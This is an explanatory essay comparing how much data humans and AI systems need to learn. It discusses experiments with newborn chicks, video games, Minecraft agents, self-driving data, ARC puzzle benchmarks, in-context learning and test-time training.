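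Part of the difficulty is that parents often talk about things that are out of the child's view. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) finds that close matches between words and scene, such as hearing "look at the ball" with a ball in view, are much rarer in children's lives than in the captioned images that train large models. A child can also turn toward a sound, pick up the ball or follow a parent's eyes. The network gets only frames shaped by someone else's choices and cannot change the view. Its errors might therefore come from weak learning or from having no control over what it sees, and the recordings alone are not enough to tell which.

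### Chicks and networks in the same room

Experiments on newborn chicks match the data far more closely, because researchers can control everything the animal has seen since it hatched. In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021), researchers moved each chick in darkness from the incubator to a chamber with display screens on two walls. For the first week of its life, the only object the chick saw was a virtual one rotating through a limited range of views. The researchers then tested whether the chick could recognize the object from angles it had never seen. Chicks grow attached to the first object they see, so a chick can show that it recognizes the object by spending time near it.

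The researchers built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine, recorded what a simulated animal would see as it moved around, and used the images to train convolutional networks, a common type of vision system. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) repeated the experiment with vision transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images and a reputation for needing enormous datasets. Both kinds of network learned to recognize the objects from new angles, as the chicks had. The study concludes that vision transformers need no more data than newborn chicks for this task.

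This is the strongest evidence that a network can match an animal's sample efficiency when both get the same experience. The networks started with no knowledge of objects, so the task does not require inborn knowledge of them, although chicks may have some. The transformers learned from images in the order an animal would see them, and their training treated images close together in time as views of the same thing. Ordinary collections of unrelated photographs lack that clue, which may be one reason these networks usually need so many images.

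The match is less exact in the test. The researchers measured what a network had learned by training a simple classifier on labeled images from the test and testing it on other images, whereas the chicks got no labels. The network also received a recording of someone else's movements, while each chick chose where to go and what to look at.

The task is also too easy to show how large any difference might be. Recognizing one familiar object from a new angle is far simpler than learning hundreds of kinds of objects, and both learners succeeded after the full week of experience. A chick might need only a day and a network the whole week, or the other way around. To find out which learns from less, researchers would have to shorten the experience until one of them failed.

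## Games, driving and robots

In the experiments with chicks and toddlers' cameras, the networks learned from movements that someone else had chosen. Game players, drivers and robots choose their own actions, which determine what they experience next. By Knoche's count, AlphaStar learned StarCraft II from about 18 years of recorded human games and 13,300 years of games against itself, while a person can become competitive in well under a year.

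### What players know before they start

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues changed how games looked without changing how they worked. In their first game, a robot has to reach a princess. Forty people finished it in just under a minute, using about 3,000 inputs. Another forty played a version with new textures that hid what the objects were, and they took two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A reinforcement learning program with a built-in reward for curiosity took about 4 million inputs to solve either version. People's advantage fell from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold, entirely because they needed more inputs.

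The main experiment used a larger game in which the player fetches a key and reaches a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. A different group of 120 people played each version.

| Change to the game | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Screen rotated, so that things fall sideways | about 3 |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
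| Plain blocks in place of recognizable objects | 4.3 |
| Background that hides where a player can walk or climb | 4.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of the enemy | 6.1 |
| Platforms and ladders that all look different | 7.6 |
| Decoy blocks that hide which things are objects | 7.7 |
| All of these visual cues about objects hidden | 20 |

General expectations helped more than specific ones. Losing the knowledge that keys open doors slowed players less than losing the expectation that distinct objects are worth investigating, or that things that look alike behave alike. Babies acquire these expectations in roughly the same order, starting with the most important. They have a basic notion of objects by two months, but don't learn to recognize particular objects quickly until about 18 to 24 months.

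The changes might have made the game harder for any learner, so Dubey and colleagues also ran the curiosity program on altered versions of the small game. It did about as well as on the original in all but one. In the version where similar things no longer looked alike, it needed nearly twice as many interactions, probably because a version of the expectation that similar things look alike is built into its convolutional network.

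Even in the 20-minute version, players could rely on objects falling down and the left key moving them left. They also had ordinary eyesight and knew that games have goals. The researchers built a harder version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and had great trouble finishing it themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

Hiding the visual cues slowed people elevenfold. If it slowed them equally in the small game, the program's disadvantage would fall from about 1,300-fold to about 120-fold. The true slowdown was probably larger, because many players quit before finishing and nobody could play for more than 30 minutes. Visual priors therefore explain at least one of the gap's three orders of magnitude. The rest could come from people's remaining priors or from a better way of learning, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

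Priors can also mislead people. In another small game with a princess, 30 people went straight to her and ended the game, missing rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### A program with human assumptions

The opposite experiment is to give a program the assumptions that people have. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) does this with a program called EMPA. EMPA starts out assuming that the world contains objects, some of which move by themselves or chase others. It also assumes that objects affect each other only when they touch, that objects of the same kind behave alike, and that the same collision always has the same result.

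EMPA represents each game as a short set of rules, such as "the player destroys blue blocks on contact" or "the player wins when no blue blocks are left". A game with ten kinds of objects has more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible sets of rules. After each move, EMPA favors the rules that best explain what has happened so far. It then plans a route to a likely win, or to a collision between two kinds of objects that have not yet touched.

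The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games in which every object was a plain colored block. They scored each player by how many levels it completed and how quickly. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 games and more efficient than people on about two thirds. DDQN, a well-known deep reinforcement learning program, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 1,000 times less efficient on 45 of those. People usually finish these games within 1,000 actions, a point at which DDQN is still choosing actions at random.

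This is good evidence that a known learning method can match people once it has suitable assumptions. But EMPA received a list of objects and their positions, so it did not have to learn to see. It also wrote its rules in a simplified form of the language that the designers had used to write the games. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that the approach might not work as well in worlds that fit its assumptions less closely. People probably get some of their assumptions from evolution and the rest from childhood, whereas EMPA got its assumptions from researchers who knew what kinds of games it would play.

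### Practice in imagination

DDQN learns directly from the results of its moves. Another approach is to learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action, and then practice on its predictions. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that learns Atari games this way.

One network turns the screen image into a compact description of the situation. A second uses that description and a possible action to predict the next situation and the points earned. A third suggests good actions, and a fourth estimates how many points will follow. Before each move, the program predicts the results of several actions, explores the better ones further and chooses the most promising. Training then makes the third network more likely to suggest that action immediately. The program also reanalyzes old moves with its latest predictions, so it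 can learn from the same experience many times.

A standard test allows a program only 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43, with a median of 1.29. It beat the human score in 15 games and fell short in 11. Its average would be about 1.5 without Breakout, where it scored nearly 14, and Demon Attack, where it scored over 12.

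Its worst failures were in games where points are hard to find at first. In Private Eye it scored 99.8, compared with 69,571 for the human. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, it scored zero. A person can guess that the chicken should cross the road, but the program has to get across by luck before it has any success to learn from. A score after two hours is also a poor measure of learning in the first few minutes, and Tsividis and colleagues say people need only those few minutes to become competent at games like these.

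Minecraft is harder because finding a diamond takes a long series of steps. Experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first program to find diamonds with no human examples or specially arranged lessons. It did so within 100 million steps, which would take 58 days of nonstop play at the game's usual 20 steps a second.

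Its successor, Dreamer 4, never played the real game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave it 2,541 hours of gameplay recorded by paid players. It first learned to predict the video from the players' actions. It then learned to imitate what they did in each of 20 tasks, such as making a pickaxe, and to predict when they would succeed. Finally, it practiced in continuations of the recordings that it generated itself, and training reinforced the actions that worked.

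Dreamer 4 trained on 2,541 hours of video. In 1,000 one-hour tests in the real game, it made an iron pickaxe 29 percent of the time and found a diamond 0.7 percent of the time. An earlier OpenAI program, VPT, had trained on 270,000 hours of video and mostly got no further than making sticks. When Dreamer 4's world model had recordings of the players' controls for only 100 of its 2,541 hours, it kept at least 85 percent of the accuracy gained from having them for every hour. Dreamer 4 is much more sample-efficient than VPT, but still far less so than people. Someone who played two hours a day would take about three and a half years to play 2,541 hours, and would by then find a diamond in far more than 0.7 percent of one-hour attempts.

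### Whether imagined games count

Byrnes thinks these results are mostly irrelevant to a comparison with people. He says that if AlphaZero had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules of chess and had simulated the other 39,999,900 internally, the 40 million games would still be an important fact about how it learns. He accepts that simulated practice is useful when real data is scarce and computation is plentiful.

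One reply is that people rehearse too. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* suggests that the brain may use its model of the world to train itself during dreams or quiet moments. Byrnes answers that this rehearsal replaces other experience instead of adding to it, since people mostly ignore their senses while rehearsing. He also doubts that people run huge numbers of fast, unconscious simulations.

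Arithmetic supports him on chess. To match AlphaZero's 44 million games in twenty years, a player would have to finish one about every 14 seconds, day and night. Unless the brain can imagine many games at once or at great speed, people learn chess from far fewer games than AlphaZero did, even counting imagined ones. Part of that advantage comes from teachers and books, which AlphaZero did not have.

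For a company training a robot, though, imagined practice saves staff time and avoids breaking anything. It still uses computation, so Byrnes's objection is strongest against anyone who cites Dreamer 4 as evidence that the brain's compute efficiency is nothing special. The objection does not undermine the claim that networks can learn from much less real experience than they once needed.

### Learning to drive

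In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel counts a teenager's 20 hours of driving practice plus about 16 years of everyday experience. He estimates that this is still at least three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed. Sixteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 93,000 hours, so taking 30 hours of lessons instead of 20 barely changes the total. The table converts three possible mileage totals for a company into hours, assuming an average speed of 30 miles an hour, and compares them with the teenager's total.

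| Miles of driving data | Hours | Compared with 25 hours of lessons | Compared with lessons and 16 years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.3 million | 130,000 times | 36 times |
| 1 billion | 33 million | 1.3 million times | 360 times |
| 10 billion | 330 million | 13 million times | 3,600 times |

Including the teenager's life divides each ratio by almost 4,000. Patel's estimate then requires between about 3 billion and 28 billion miles. That is plausible for Tesla, which can collect recordings from its customers' cars. Waymo's own fleet is much smaller, so its ratio is probably lower unless simulated miles count.

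Mileage is only a rough guide to how much data the software needed, because most miles are uneventful and a company can train on a small selection of them. The software also has to meet a higher standard. A teenager can get a license despite being a much riskier driver than an experienced adult, but a company that removes the driver needs a car that drives more safely than most people. Serious crashes are so rare that it takes many millions of miles just to show that a car avoids them. These differences could reduce the ratio considerably, but it is hard to say by how much.

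A ratio of hours also doesn't capture what may be the teenager's most impressive ability, which is applying knowledge from the rest of life to driving. Almost none of those 93,000 hours involved driving, but they taught the teenager how objects move and what pedestrians are likely to do, and the teenager could use that on the road after a few lessons. A driving company's data, by contrast, is nearly all about driving.

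Part of Knoche's explanation is that the computer in a car is too small. It has to react in a fraction of a second with limited memory and power, so companies train a small model on a lot of data. He thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Such a model would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current onboard computer. If the two years are nonstop, they total about 17,500 hours, 700 times as long as the lessons but less than a fifth of the teenager's total experience.

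*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* found that larger versions of DreamerV3 scored higher and needed less data. Estimating how far this trend can go would require scaling laws, but the Dreamer results are far from showing that a thousandfold larger model could learn to drive in 25 hours.

The size of the car's computer also limits only the model that is finally installed in the car. A company could train a huge model in a data center and test it in a simulator, or in a van with enough chips to run it. If that model learned to drive in 30 hours, the company could use it to train a smaller one. Small onboard computers may therefore explain why today's cars need so much data, but pointing to them does not meet Byrnes's challenge to find a general learning algorithm that could learn as the teenager does. Of the ideas still missing, Knoche emphasizes how to train a world model that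 carries over to new situations.

Nobody has built a self-driving car this way, which is reasonable but indirect evidence for Byrnes. A company that already has billions of miles of recordings gains little from an experiment that doesn't use them. Nobody has recorded a whole childhood to train on either. Until someone tries, the lack of a working example shows that the method is not easy or not obviously profitable, but current algorithms may still be able to do it.

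### Operating a robot

Patel says that a person can learn to operate almost any humanoid robot or robot arm by remote control within hours, while AI trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still cannot do complex, open-ended work with the same machines. The operator's decades of experience using their hands explain some of this gap. But the amount of experience alone does not explain it, because the demonstrations total many times the hours the operator has been awake.

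The kind of experience may matter more. The operator's past experience includes touch and constant correction of his own mistakes, while a robot model learns mostly from recordings of other people's successes. It cannot easily practice as a child does, because a half-trained robot may hurt someone or break. World models could help with that. Hafner and colleagues trained one on robot videos, and people could steer the simulated robot to pick up objects and move a towel. They did not use it to train a real robot, so it is unclear how much real practice such training would save. Robots are probably the best remaining example of a large human advantage at learning new tasks, since a person can already do useful work by operating the same hardware.

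### Unfamiliar games with no instructions

Recent evidence from puzzle games suggests the opposite. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests how efficiently AI systems learn new skills. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has at least six levels. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that players would need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and agents. They tried to give people and machines the same useful priors, whereas Dubey and colleagues had removed them.

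The score counts actions, which makes it a measure of sample efficiency. For each level, the foundation uses as its baseline the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system that takes twice as many gets a quarter of the credit, because the penalty grows with the square of the ratio. Later levels count for more. *Schema* (2026) reports 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official tests and 55 private ones for a competition.

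When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI score on the semi-private games was 0.51 percent. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best score by July was still only 7.78 percent, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the standard conditions and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own memory features. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100 percent with the same kind of features.

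Memory accounted for much of the difference. Under the standard conditions, a model keeps only the notes it writes down and loses the rest of its reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored higher when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the result with memory is the fairer comparison with people.

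The software around a model can also supply a method. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 reached 99 percent on the public games this way, without changes to their parameters. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5 from 30 to 100 percent with a different system. The method resembles EMPA's, but the models did not start with a list of the rules a game could have. GPT-6 Astra also described the games in its notes, using a compact symbolic shorthand of its own.

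In one version of the test with memory, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI could solve the games. A trained model can therefore need less experience than a person to learn an unfamiliar game. This is evidence against the general claim that AI needs far more data for each new skill.

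The comparison does favor the model in one way. Only actions count, so GPT-6 Astra can reason at length before each move without lowering its score. The human players received $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed, which gave them a reason to finish but no reason to save moves. Some of them may have pressed keys to learn things they could have worked out by thinking for a minute.

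The model took few actions, but its best run cost about $18,800, or $340 for each of the 55 games. A human player cost about $18 per completed game, nearly all of it for the person's time. In the separate competition, systems had to run offline on one GPU within nine hours, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 percent. Neither the cost nor the time limit includes the computation used to train the models beforehand.

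The models may have trained on similar puzzles. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 on an older version of the test, the model used the correct color for each number without being told the code, which suggests that it had trained on such puzzles. Developers could also generate many games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 for training. The semi-private games are meant to differ from the public ones, so memorized solutions would not be enough, but practice with the format could still help.

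The games are also much simpler than a street or a kitchen. They wait for the player to move, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A model can work out a few exact rules and reason from them to a solution, but a self-driving car has to react in real time to traffic that no short list of rules can predict.

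## Learning from a few examples in the context window

Without any change to its parameters, GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games in fewer actions than a typical human player. It kept everything it learned about a game in its context window, the text and images that a model can take into account at once. People who doubt that humans have a large learning advantage rely heavily on this ability when they compare an educated adult with a pretrained model and count only the examples each needs from then on.

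### How a network with fixed parameters can learn

Nearly all LLMs are transformers, which represent each token as a long list of numbers and update that list in dozens of layers. Learning from the input depends mainly on the attention layers. For each token, an attention layer computes a query (what to look for in the earlier text), a key (what later tokens' queries are compared with) and a value (the information to pass on). The layer multiplies the current token's query by the key of every earlier token to score how well they match. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, then adds the weighted average of the values to the current token's list. The parameters that produce queries, keys and values are the same for every text, but the weights depend on the text, so earlier examples can change how the model processes later ones.

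Suppose a story mentions Marrow Lane, a street that isn't in the training data. One attention layer records in the list of numbers for "Lane" that "Marrow" came just before it. When "Marrow" appears again, a later layer searches for tokens that followed "Marrow", finds "Lane" and raises the probability that "Lane" comes next. Researchers call this arrangement an induction head. It lets the model learn the street's name from one example, and similar matching on more abstract features may explain how models learn a notation or a style.

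### Gradient descent inside the model

Attention may also be able to do something closer to training. Networks are trained by gradient descent, which adjusts their parameters to reduce their errors. For example, a tiny learner might multiply its input by a single number, *w*, which starts at zero. It gets two examples, in which 1 becomes 3 and 2 becomes 6, and has to predict what 4 becomes. One step of gradient descent multiplies each input by its error, sums the results and adds a fraction of the total to *w*. The errors are 3 and 6, so the total is 1 × 3 + 2 × 6 = 15. With a fraction of one fifth, *w* becomes 3 and the prediction for 4 is 12.

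A simplified attention layer reaches the same answer without computing *w*. It multiplies the new input by each earlier input, which gives 4 and 8, and uses these products to weight the earlier outputs: 4 × 3 + 8 × 6 = 60. It then takes a fifth of this total to get 12. The two methods always agree because they multiply the same numbers in a different order. A deeper network can carry out more steps. According to *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023), simplified transformers can learn this method when trained on such problems, with step sizes adapted to the inputs they usually receive. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the theory to sorting examples into categories with the type of attention used in real language models.

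It is less clear that chatbots work this way, since developers train them mostly on ordinary text, not lists of solved equations. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) points out that the order of the examples can change a language model's answer, while a gradient step computed over all the examples at once gives the same result in any order. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) rechecked earlier evidence that the two processes change a model's internal activity in similar ways. It found that untrained networks, which cannot learn from context, scored about as high on the same measures of similarity.

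This dispute matters less for sample efficiency than it might seem, because either way a very inefficient training process can produce an efficient learner. If learning in context is ordinary gradient descent, its speed must come from what the model already represents, since the same rule needed trillions of tokens to build those representations. If it is something better, the model acquired it during pretraining.

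### Total and marginal efficiency

When GPT-3 appeared in 2020, people disagreed about whether it was already sample-efficient, partly because some were measuring total efficiency, which counts all the data a learner has received since birth or random initialization, and others marginal efficiency, which counts only the data needed to learn one more skill. GPT-3 was trained on over a thousand times as much text as a person reads while growing up, so its total efficiency at language was poor. But it could often do a new text task after a few examples, or use a fact that had appeared only once, a few lines earlier.

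Counting everything an adult has seen and heard narrows the difference in total data. But the comparison should then also include the skills that experience makes possible, such as walking and cooking, which GPT-3 did not have. GPT-3's defenders can answer that a person who had received only text would be bad at those things too. Nobody has trained a brain-sized network on a lifetime of varied experience, so neither side can prove its point about total data.

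Marginal efficiency is easier to test, but a model can look like a faster learner than it is. Three English words with their French translations only show a model that the task is translation, which it learned in pretraining. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers after a few worked examples but got most five-digit sums wrong, although the method is the same. A good test needs to use material that the model is unlikely to have seen before, and to give people the same material to learn from.

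### A language from one grammar book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences, and asked them to translate between Kalamang and English. One of the researchers, who did not know Kalamang either, learned it from the same material. The researchers scored translations from 0 to 100 by how closely the spelling overlapped with a correct translation. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while the person scored 51.6 and 57.0. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5, which could read the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

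This is close to the comparison the skeptics ask for. Both learners had extensive prior training and used the same few hundred pages, and the person's lead disappeared within about a year. But the comparison included only one person, so we don't know how a typical adult would do.

The model may also have learned differently from a person. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024) separated the book's translated example sentences from its explanations of grammar, and found that nearly all of the benefit came from the examples. For one test sentence, the model came close to the right words for "coconut leaves" only when it had the examples without the explanations, and its translation was worst when it had the whole book. A human student can read that a language puts the verb last and apply the rule immediately. If models get little from such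 explanations, they lack one of the main ways that people learn from fewer examples. However, the experiment tested models from 2024, and newer ones reason at length before they answer, which could help them apply a stated rule.

Invented languages allow a closer comparison. In an experiment by Lake and Baroni, published in *Nature* in 2023, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean repeating something three times, so that "dax fep" means three red circles. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then followed new instructions correctly about 81 percent of the time. A small transformer with the same 14 examples in its input scored about 82 percent. The two learned about equally well from the examples, but their preparation was very different. The researchers had first trained the transformer on a huge number of similar languages in which the words kept changing their meanings,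 so it had to learn to work them out from the examples each time, an approach called meta-learning. The people had no practice with such puzzles, but they had used a real language all their lives.

### Puzzles with two to four examples

The best-known test of marginal efficiency is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each puzzle has two to four pairs of colored grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by reflecting a shape or letting colored cells fall to the bottom. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, released in March 2025, combine several steps and take people about three to five minutes.

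These puzzles are harder for people than their reputation suggests. *H-ARC* (2024) gave each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle to about ten people recruited online, who had three attempts at it. At least one person solved 98.8 percent of the puzzles, but the average score was 64 percent on the set that researchers normally use to test AI. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize recruited more than 400 members of the public in San Diego, and its leaderboard gives people a score of 100 percent. That score means only that at least two people solved each puzzle, as *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains. Usually nine or ten people tried each puzzle and an average of about 4.8 solved it, so a typical person would score about 53 percent or lower.

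Even that figure depends on how the test worked. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced the newer puzzles, reports that its 407 participants had a wide range of experience with math and programming. They earned $5 for each puzzle they solved and had 90 minutes in total, so it made sense to skip the hard ones. They would probably have scored higher with more patience. But the organizers discarded puzzles that fewer than two people could solve, which made the final set easier for people.

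AI passed the average person on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles when GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 percent at $1.90 per puzzle, although *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* (Johnivan, 2025) gives the human average as 60 percent. It also reports that people cost ARC Prize about $17 per puzzle. Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 85 percent. In the annual competition, where systems must solve unpublished puzzles offline, the winning score was 24 percent in 2025. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25 percent and that three other teams passed 85 percent.

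Given the same two to four examples in an ARC puzzle, the best systems now find the rule more often than an average person does. But the systems have usually practiced on similar puzzles, while most of the people had never seen one. ARC Prize publishes about a thousand puzzles for training, and competitors can generate many more.

### Seeing the puzzles as pictures

Small networks trained only on ARC puzzles give a better idea of how much experience the task requires. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) presents one with 18 million parameters that treats each grid as a picture. Language models usually read a grid as a string of symbols, one row after another, so they have to learn that a cell is next to the one above it. The vision network starts with a two-dimensional layout, and it trains on the same puzzle in different positions and sizes so that it learns to ignore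 position and size.

The network first trains on 400 kinds of puzzle, with about 1,000 examples of each. For each new puzzle, it trains again on that puzzle's two to four examples, which takes about 70 seconds on one GPU. Researchers call this test-time training. To get more out of so few examples, the program flips and rotates the grids and swaps their colors. It then makes predictions from 510 differently placed copies of the new grid and submits the two most common answers. It solved 54.5 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles, and several such networks combined solved 60.4 percent.

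| Learner | Puzzles | Score in percent |
|---|---|---|
| Average person in *H-ARC* | ARC-AGI-1 | 64 |
| Combined vision networks from Hu and colleagues | ARC-AGI-1 | 60.4 |
| Average person | ARC-AGI-2 | about 53 or lower |
| Network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch | ARC-AGI-2 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | ARC-AGI-2 | 52.9 |
| Winner of the 2026 competition | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25 |

The vision network therefore came close to the average person on ARC-AGI-1 with no knowledge of language and no training on photographs. A 30-by-30 grid with ten colors contains at most about 3,000 bits, so all 400,000 pairs of training grids come to less than 300 megabytes. At 12 million bits a second, the eyes send the brain that much in just over three minutes. This is strong evidence that learning from a few examples does not require a lifetime of data. But the training data was unusually well chosen,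 because people wrote programs to generate most of it and illustrate rules much like those in the test, whereas people get very little practice in ordinary life at turning one colored grid into another.

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained another small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on a gaming GPU. Each puzzle had its own set of adjustable numbers, and the network trained on the examples from all the puzzles together, including the test puzzles, whose answers were hidden. The same approach scored only 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The network in the table did much better but was still well behind people and large pretrained models. Good visual assumptions seem to be enough for many one-step puzzles, but pretrained models seem to have something else that helps with multi-step puzzles and that small networks mostly lack.

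### Hundreds of experts for one skill

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that people have the advantage even when the comparison covers only learning a new skill after pretraining, because a pretrained model still needs hundreds of experts for each skill. Data companies advertise for specialists to turn old files into polished Word documents and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. These experts also write scoring guides and explain their reasoning. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, far less often than a model does in reinforcement learning. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on this expert data, which they would have little reason to do if a model could learn a job from a manual and a few examples.

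Even if a model can do a job perfectly well from instructions, companies could still have a reason to pay experts for training data, because the model has to process the instructions again in every session. If the instructions take 100,000 tokens and customers start a billion sessions, the model processes 100 trillion tokens, two and a half times as many as the largest open training sets contain. Paying experts once may be cheaper. A company also wants the model to handle every customer's version of the job, while a trainee only has to suit one office. The amount of expert data that companies buy is therefore an upper limit on how much a model needs to become useful at a skill, and the true amount might be far lower.

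But this reply doesn't explain all the spending. If manuals and examples were usually enough, companies could have their models read the manuals, do the tasks and train on the results, with experts only checking samples. The continued demand for experts suggests that many skills are hard to put into a context window. A polished document depends on hundreds of small judgments that its writer may never have written down. New employees learn to make these judgments through months of corrections.

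The ARC results and Patel's examples involve different kinds of skill. A grid puzzle has one exact rule, which three examples are enough to identify, while legal drafting has no such rule. Models now match or beat people at the margin when a short explanation or a few examples define the task completely. For skills that take people months, no experiment has given a person and a model the same instructions and corrections and counted how many each needed.

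### When the context ends

A model normally loses what it learned from its context when a new session begins, because its parameters are the same as at the start of the last one. Byrnes doubts that a brain is just an enormous LLM, partly because LLMs lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training.

A larger context window only postpones the loss. An employee who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 21,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. A window of a million tokens would hold 47 working days of this, or about nine weeks, and a model that also has to keep its own reasoning would fill it much sooner. Attention also takes more computation as the text grows, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

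Models have also tended to miss details in long contexts that they would have found in a short text, especially details in the middle. This problem may be shrinking. When GPT-6 Astra came out, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting difficulties with long contexts. But a model that can find any sentence in a long record may not have learned from it what an experienced employee would have learned.

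Developers get around the limit by saving information outside the parameters, as OpenAI did with the memory features it used for ARC-AGI-3. In one game, no leading model got past the first level under the standard conditions, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these features. Alexis Fox and colleagues won the 2026 competition's best paper prize with a system that, by Faisal's account, keeps a complete record of what the model saw and did and lets it search that record with code. Saving information this way works well for facts, such as a client's dislike of abbreviations. It probably works less well for skills that people improve through practice, because the model has to rebuild the skill from its notes every time.

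### Writing the context into the parameters

A model can also be trained on what it has just read, but a few rounds of ordinary training on a text teach it little. In 2025, Zweiger and colleagues trained a language model on short passages and then asked it questions about them with the passages removed. Its score rose only from 32.7 to 33.5 percent. In their method, SEAL, the model first writes out implications of the passage and then trains on those as well. Reinforcement learning rewards it for writing whatever most improves its later answers. This raised the score to 47 percent. However, as the model learned more passages in sequence, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

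Eyuboglu and colleagues, also in 2025, left the model's parameters unchanged and trained a compact substitute for the context, which they called a cartridge. The model generates both sides of many practice conversations about a text, and training adjusts the cartridge until the model answers as it would with the text in its context window. This matched ordinary in-context learning with about a fortieth of the memory. On the Kalamang test, it let a model with a window of 128,000 tokens use 484,000 tokens of material. A company could prepare a cartridge from a manual once and use it in every session, which would avoid most of the computation needed to reread the manual. But the practice conversations take a lot of computation, and the cartridge can't contain a skill that the model was unable to learn from the text.

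Test-time training on ARC shows that gradient descent can learn a new rule from as few as two examples, which contradicts the claim that deep learning always needs thousands. But its success depends on people knowing which changes to the examples keep them valid. Flipping a grid or swapping its colors, for example, produces another valid puzzle. Nobody has a list of such changes for bookkeeping, where swapping two numbers may turn a correct entry into a wrong one.

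Hu and colleagues also restart training from the same pretrained network for each puzzle, so nothing learned from one test puzzle carries over to the next. This suits a test made up of unrelated puzzles, but an employee's hundredth task is easier because of the first 99. The forgetting in SEAL suggests that current methods still have trouble accumulating even simple facts. These methods therefore answer the part of Patel's objection about the number of examples, at least for narrow tasks with exact rules, but they help much less with skills that build up over months of work.

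## Whether people generalize better instead of needing fewer examples

Two students can each work through 100 algebra problems and do equally well on another of the same kind, yet only one of them may be able to solve a problem in an unfamiliar form. Researchers call this ability to handle cases unlike the ones learned from generalization. If people's advantage is in generalization, the number of examples they need doesn't measure it, and a model could learn from as little data as a person and still be less reliable.

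### Three versions of the idea

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made this case in November 2025 in an interview that Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this the most fundamental problem. It puzzled him that models did so well on hard tests but had so little effect on the economy. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first while fixing the second. The puzzle remains, since Epoch AI found in November 2026 that none of six recent models met its standard for employees on tasks from its own work.

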